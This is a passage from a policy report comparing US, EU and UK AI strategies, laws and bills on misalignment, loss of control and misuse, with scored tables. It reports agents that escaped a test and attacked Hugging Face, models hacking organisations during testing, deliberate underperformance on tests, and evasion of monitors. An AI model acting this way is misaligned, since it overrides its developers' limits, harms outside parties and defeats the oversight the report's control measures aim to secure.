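- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

Developers also had to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The order therefore reached step 4 for loss of control a year before China's first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared. But it only required developers to report, so a company whose model had copied itself during a test could have told the government and carried on.

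The order told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. It also called for rules requiring federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Two years later, Andrew Yao proposed a privacy-protecting form of this screening at the Tengchong forum.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 called for the government itself to test AI models. It made the AI Safety Institute, an office within the federal standards agency NIST, the main contact for AI developers. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. A companion framework barred agencies from using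 AI to remove people from the president's decisions about nuclear weapons.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a sharp political shift after 2023. That year, OpenAI was openly calling for licences for powerful models and governments met at Bletchley. The federal government later became concerned about overregulation and opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI.

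### America's AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has more in common with China's AI Plus policy than with Biden's order, because it is mainly about building and using AI. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The introduction presents AI as a race that the United States must win and calls the plan "our roadmap to victory". Under the last of the plan's three general principles, officials should stop people from misusing or stealing advanced technology, and should monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

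The most relevant section for loss of control is on interpretability, control and robustness, where robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to trick it. In the text archived by AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a page in a database of AI policy documents, officials admit that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. They recommend three actions:

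- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research agency, should start a programme on all three subjects.
- The next national research plan should give them priority.
- Agencies and universities should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses, including in how well people can control their use.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, expected each of these actions to be useful for frontier AI security. But the White House justifies the research by saying that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence, where lives are at stake, and does not suggest that a system might work against its operators. The two concerns overlap, since a method that shows why a model misidentified a vehicle might also reveal an unwanted goal. A programme focused on military reliability could still neglect deception, because an engineer checking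 that a targeting system works in fog has no reason to check whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

The White House recommends research on "AI control systems" without defining them. Among AI safety researchers, "AI control" often means methods that prevent harm even if a model is trying to evade the people overseeing it. Without a definition, DARPA could work on that problem or on more ordinary engineering.

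The plan is much clearer about misuse. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It calls for the government to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It also calls for the government to test foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave, and to recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. The plan argues that because American models are ahead, a danger found in one shows what foreign adversaries will soon have.

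On biosecurity, America's AI Action Plan recommends that every institution receiving federal research funds use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on suppliers' assurances, and for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Without shared data, someone turned away by one company could try another. These measures would work whether or not a customer had used AI, so they depend less on developers' ability to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models.

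In a section on incident response, America's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST ensure the standards and technical capabilities of incident response teams cover AI. It also recommends that federal procedures for cyber incidents take account of AI systems and require agencies' information security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers. The section covers systems that fail or are attacked, and has no separate procedure for a system that resists its operators.

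America's AI Action Plan does not contain the terms "misalignment", "loss of control", "catastrophic risk", "existential risk", "AGI" or "superintelligence". It uses "alignment" to mean how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points. The plan also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, and that federal agencies buy language models only from developers that keep them free of ideological bias. Chinese regulators likewise combine technical safety with political content, but their rules apply to public AI services, while the American recommendation on bias covers government purchases.

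### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

A month earlier, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the agency meant to carry out much of this work. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported at the time. In his announcement, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

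CAISI continued much of the work, remaining the developers' main contact in government and still relying on voluntary testing. For this report, the most important change is the phrase "demonstrable risks". Laboratories could already test whether a chatbot gave a novice useful advice about a pathogen. But serious loss of control was harder to demonstrate before it happened, so CAISI had less reason to work on it.

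CAISI is also easy to change because, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Congress has never formally authorised it. A draft bill of June 2026 would authorise it and allow it $100 million a year for three years. By October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

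### White House documents in 2026

At the end of 2025 the administration was still mainly trying to remove obstacles to the AI industry. In his December executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI began to take them seriously after the announcement.

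Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals almost entirely with cyberattacks. Most of it concerns protecting government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities, including a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs. For the models themselves, it sets up a voluntary procedure:

1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what result makes a system a "covered frontier model".
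2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose the partners that will get early access, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order rules out using this procedure to create a compulsory licence. Its narrow scope would exclude a model with modest hacking skills, even if that model were very good at designing pathogens. It would also miss a model that deliberately did badly on the tests, a behaviour that China's framework described three months later.

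In September, after the Hugging Face break-in in July, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two weeks later he signed a safety agreement with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

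The accord comes closer to addressing misalignment than any other White House text. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and a committee of independent directors receives the results. The signatories add that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. If a model fails a check, the only step they specify is that the company must fix the problem.

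On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) refers to the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" and to "limitless opportunities", but does not mention any risk (text as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

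The new name, "Super Intelligence", covers everything that American law already defines as AI. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), that is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This includes film recommendation systems, so anyone searching federal documents for concern about superintelligence will find many false matches.

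Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) reports that its charter covers biosecurity and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. The group must report within 120 days. Its subjects include the consequences of excessive regulation and whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group has already told laboratories to report rogue behaviour by their systems.

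The Justice Department's task force has a narrower purpose. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a memorandum of 13 October that directs the task force against misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. Prosecutors would be expected to focus on cases like these, in which a person or company is to blame.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most detailed federal text on AI agents that act without instructions. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies define a "control incident" as agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits on their task or the means of human oversight. The definition excludes actions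 ordered by an operator or an attacker, so it separates these incidents from misuse more clearly than most official texts do.

The agencies recommend that developers give an agent only the access it needs, and watch especially for ways it could copy a model's parameters. They also recommend placing decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not, and deciding in advance when to shut it down. Developers are advised to stop the agent if it misbehaves, if a monitor fails or if something tampers with the monitor. This partly addresses the risk that an agent will try to disable its own supervision. The practices resemble those in the appendix on agents in version 3.0 of China's framework, released a month earlier. Both documents are voluntary, but the American agencies concentrate on training and testing, where the Hugging Face attack began, while the Chinese framework covers a much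 wider range of uses.

### The bills in Congress

The main House bill on frontier AI has broadened over time. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that required large developers to report serious safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with state laws and found that it required developers to report some incidents even if nobody had been harmed. But unlike the state laws, the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, so discovering such deception would not by itself have required a company to report it.

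The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought this restriction would make it harmful overall.

In July the two representatives introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, with four other sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

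Trahan revised the bill in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill treats recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself, as a separate source of catastrophic risk. The bill also now sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, so it no longer has the feature Bullock objected to. Obernolte has not formally backed this version.

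Two more proposals followed within weeks: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

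| Bill | Main hazard | Means | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Catastrophic risk, including from AI that trains its own successors | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Release of a dangerous advanced model | A licence, with government approval before release | Independent organisations |
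| SAFE AI Act, draft | Dangerous models, models that act in unintended ways, and development too fast for people to oversee | Binding safety standards, liability, limits on the growth of capabilities, and a power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The bills would apply at different stages, which matters for loss of control. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, but a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not escaped from a product on sale. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into them, and set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

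The draft's liability rule would address misalignment by making a developer pay for the harm if its model took an action the developer did not intend and hurt someone outside the company. This would give companies a reason to look for unwanted behaviour that regulators have not thought of. The rule would do little about a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. Maloy is the bill's only Republican supporter.

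Several other proposals deal with controlling AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme that covers loss of control.

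Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have gone further and announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence. WLRN reports that they define it as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, or that could dominate people, including by overthrowing the government. Matching human abilities is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, so the ban could apply much earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The executive branch now uses almost the same word for technology it wants every agency to adopt.

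### White House strategies and congressional bills

White House documents since 2025 rely mainly on voluntary cooperation and are most specific about threats from hostile people, while the recent bills would impose duties and deal more directly with what AI systems might do by themselves. They differ partly because they serve different purposes. A strategy directs agencies on behalf of a president who has made AI dominance a goal, whereas a bill's sponsors can propose strict duties that they will not have to administer and, in most cases, do not expect to pass unchanged.

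Voluntary arrangements can also become more binding in practice than their wording suggests. The Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licence would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trump's June order had expressly ruled out basing a licence on its own testing procedure.

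The scores below use the five-step scale. Measures against nuclear, biological or chemical weapons count towards catastrophic risk even if that term does not appear in the document. A document must place a duty on developers to score 4, so an order for officials to arrange voluntary tests scores 3. A dash means that the published summaries of a bill do not give enough detail to score it.

| Document | Misalignment | Loss of control | Misuse | Catastrophic or existential risk |
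|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Future of AI* (2016) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| National security memorandum (2024) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Executive order on AI and cybersecurity (June 2026) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| White House accord (September 2026) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Order renaming AI (September 2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
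| Agencies' practices for control incidents (October 2026) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (November 2026) | – | 4 | – | 4 |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | – | – | – | 4 |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (2026) | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |

The accord and the agencies' practices score 3 for loss of control because they address agents that exceed their instructions, although neither discusses a loss of control from which people could not recover. The FRONTIER Act scores 4 on the assumption that its category for self-improving AI includes the danger of people losing control of it. The 2016 report scores higher than the Action Plan on misalignment and loss of control, even though it recommends that superintelligence have little influence on policy. The scale measures how far a text goes in addressing a risk, not the level of concern behind it.

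Like China's AI Plus policy and 15th Five-Year Plan, the Action Plan does not address misalignment, and all three score 0. It scores slightly higher than the two Chinese plans on loss of control, receiving 1 for its research on control, the same score the Chinese Academy of Sciences received for a similar research problem. The June 2026 order, like AI Plus, addresses neither misalignment nor loss of control. Trump's renaming order, like the Chinese 2049 report as publicly summarised, announces an era of superintelligence without considering that people might fail to control it. The Action Plan goes further on misuse than China's national plans, which do not mention terrorists or criminals using AI to make weapons.

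In both countries, the main plan leaves out risks that technical agencies describe in detail. The United States also has draft laws that would let a regulator stop a dangerous model, but their future depends heavily on the president. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may find some Republican support, but that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. His Super Intelligence Force is due to report to him a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

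## How do European Union and British documents treat these risks?

Unlike China and the US federal government, the European Union has a law in force that requires AI developers to guard against loss of control. Its plans for promoting AI barely mention this risk. Britain took misaligned AGI seriously in its 2021 strategy and has built a government institute that tests frontier models, but ministers have postponed the law they promised in 2024.

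### The EU's growth plans

In December 2018 the European Commission and the member states agreed a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence. They wanted investment to reach €20 billion a year and hoped Europe would become known for ethical and secure AI. A short section on security mentioned attacks on AI systems and malicious uses of AI. The plan did not discuss systems that people cannot control.

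The Commission followed it in April 2025 with the AI Continent Action Plan. AIwire's *European Commission Targets AI Sovereignty With New Action Plan* (2025) describes five pillars meant to increase computing capacity, encourage innovation and spread AI through the economy. By then the Commission expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, quote this forecast and dismiss it as speculation that the Commission took from technology executives. More than 200 scientists and scholars have asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to retract similar claims.

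Von der Leyen told a budget conference that the Commission once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* quotes the remark and concludes that Europe is underprepared for AGI. The Commission used the forecast mainly as a reason to build more computing power. A government that expects human-level AI within a year or two has at least as much reason to plan how people will keep control of it.

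The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025 covers the adoption side of the same programme. It asks organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, and commits about €1 billion to this. At the launch, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also announced EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*).

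Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy, presented a newer, advisory blueprint for industrial AI on 30 November 2026 that continues in this direction. According to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*, he counts 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that the blueprint's proposals require AI to "preserve human agency", much the same assurance as in China's 2049 report.

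Growth plans can also address risk. In September 2026 a group of economists and former officials, including the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, published an independent Transformative AI Strategy for Europe. It calls for €100 billion for data centres, and according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026), it would also add AI threats such as cyberattacks and biological dangers to governments' crisis plans.

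### Control and alignment in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk".

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

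Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers.

The articles that impose these duties do not mention misalignment. The explanation comes in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts and regulators interpret an EU law but do not impose duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the fullest list of dangers. It includes:

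- "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks and interference with critical infrastructure
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city

The recital attributes the first of these to "international approaches". The wording comes almost unchanged from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed a month before EU negotiators agreed on the Act. China and the United States therefore endorsed the same description of misalignment that now guides the interpretation of European law, but only the EU attached duties to it.

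### From recital to procedure: the Code of Practice

The Act does not explain how a company should test for "issues of control". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides this guidance. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show some other way of meeting its duties under the Act.

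The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Every signatory must examine four risks:

- **CBRN:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or makes such an attack more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
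- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to democratic processes or a dangerous concentration of power. It then works through the following steps:

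1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will assess risks and what safeguards each level of risk would require. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy.
2. **Analyse each risk.** The company develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Qualified outside evaluators must normally run tests too, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
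3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares the results with its risk levels and adds a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model and safeguards may fail.
4. **Stop or proceed.** If any risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes any further.
5. **Report.** The AI Office receives a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

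Step 4 applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a signatory could have to halt work on an unreleased model. Published accounts of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mention no condition that would require such a pause, and Biden's order contained none.

Still, the company sets its own risk levels. The Code requires them to be measurable, to depend on what the model can do, and to include at least one level that the model has not reached. It does not set the level at which a model becomes too dangerous, so two laboratories could reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. The AI Office would then have to judge whether each had justified its choice.

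A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on sale. During development, it may rely on lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. A dangerous ability that appeared between those points could go unnoticed while the company was already using the model internally.

### What a signatory must do about loss of control

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. Under the Code, a company has to act once people can no longer reliably direct a model, even if they could still switch it off. This lower threshold makes sense for a regulator, because a duty that began only once control could not be regained would come too late.

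The Code lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and building other AI systems without human direction. Almost all concern the model's own behaviour. The definition might also cover passive loss of control, but the Code does not tell companies to test for it.

A hypothetical laboratory might define one risk level by whether a model can complete a day's programming without supervision, and the next by whether it can disable a monitoring program in tests. Before releasing a model at the higher level, the laboratory would have to show that its safeguards still worked when the model tried to get around them. It would also have to use testing methods that make the model less likely to perform badly on purpose.

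The Code's security rules treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Companies must run models in sandboxes so that the models cannot copy their own parameters to outside computers. Protection of the parameters ends once a developer publishes them for anyone to download. For an open-weight model, most of these controls can therefore work only until publication.

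If something does go wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

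The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so the rule works well only if companies know what their models are doing.

### Amendments and delays

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

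The delay did not apply to frontier models. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that they did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. As a result, the EU began enforcing its rules on loss of control more than a year before its rules on ordinary high-risk uses such as recruitment software.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the amendments also gave the AI Office supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One regulator can therefore examine both a model and the agent built from it.

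Legislators added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). The maximum for breaking the rules on frontier models is €15 million or 3%. The Act therefore sets its largest penalties for practices that legislators consider unacceptable in themselves, rather than for the risks that could kill the most people.

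### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order safeguards and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It had little time to prepare for a difficult case. The Hugging Face attack had taken place in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

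The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, perhaps because Virkkunen announced the requests that weekend. The requests covered safety, security, outside testing, monitoring after release and copyright.

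Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU regards people losing control of AI as one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). But Cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she also suggested companies' warnings about human extinction could be part of their marketing, and that she sees the current risks as mainly in cybersecurity. The two positions are compatible, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers is both a cybersecurity problem and a failure of control.

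In September, in connection with these incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could use its strongest power and restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Days later, von der Leyen joined the calls for a slower pace, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

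A recall would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during a test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers such cases. One answer is in the Code, whose signatories promise to manage risks throughout development and to report cyberattacks that involve their models. The rules are less clear for a company that has not signed, or for a model that its developer never intends to sell in Europe. The Act regulates products on the European market, but a model can attack a European company from a laboratory in California.

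On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). If so, the reporting deadlines may never start in some of the most important cases.

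In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

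Such checks would take more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts the new enforcement team at 38 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

### Germany's strategy

Germany's national AI strategy takes a much narrower view of the technology than EU law does. The federal government adopted it in November 2018 with €3 billion for the period to 2025, and raised the sum to €5 billion in 2020. The strategy was based on "weak" AI, which solves specific problems, rather than "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellect. Loss of control to a highly capable general system was therefore outside its scope.

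German ministers have since changed their view of the technology. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, has said in a speech that machines now "surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane criticise the speech for offering no evidence. His ministry still opposes halting development. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, a spokesman said that stopping AI development in Europe was not a workable option, according to trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*. A few days later, von der Leyen called for a slower pace, not a halt, so the two statements do not directly conflict.

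The gap in Germany's strategy has little legal effect. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, and the AI Office in Brussels supervises frontier models. A German developer of such a model would have the same duties as OpenAI. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI, and these uses are closer to the "weak" AI that the strategy was written for.

### Britain: early concern, no duties

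Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 dealt mostly with investment, skills and adoption over ten years. Unusually for a growth plan, it also stated that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The government noted that concern about such systems extended beyond the fringes of the field. Officials were to assess long-term risks and work with researchers and the security services on ways to reduce catastrophic ones. The strategy did not yet propose any specific safeguards.

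Two years later the government published scenarios for AI in 2030 and then hosted a summit on these risks at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

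The signatories said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including by testing their systems. They did not set a threshold, a deadline or a penalty, and each country remained free to choose its own rules. This probably made it easier for China and the United States to sign the same text. It also limits what readers can infer from their signatures, because neither government had to change its policy afterwards.

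Around the time of the summit, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. Developers give it access voluntarily. The people who led work on the EU's Code admired its success in hiring researchers from leading laboratories but pointed out in July 2025 that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Britain's expert testers could not compel a company to fix a problem. The EU had that power but too few experts.

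In July 2024 the new Labour government used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme, to promise requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. By June 2025 ministers had postponed the bill by at least a year because they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

Meanwhile, growth became the priority. The government backed the 50 recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, including special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. Clifford also wanted the government to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and to protect people from the "most significant risks" of AI, but he did not specify those risks.

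In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI systems under human control. This work does not fit well with the move from misalignment towards misuse that the institute's new name suggests. The name that the American government gave its own institute in June 2025 suggests the same move.

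### Comparing the plans with the laws

The scores below use the five-step scale, and a dash marks an uncertain score. The AI Act scores 4 for misalignment and loss of control because its duties cover all systemic risks and recital 110 lists control and alignment problems among them.

| Document | Misalignment | Loss of control | Misuse | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Coordinated Plan (2018) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
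| EU AI Continent Action Plan (2025) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| EU Apply AI Strategy (2025) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| German AI strategy (2018) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| UK National AI Strategy (2021) | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

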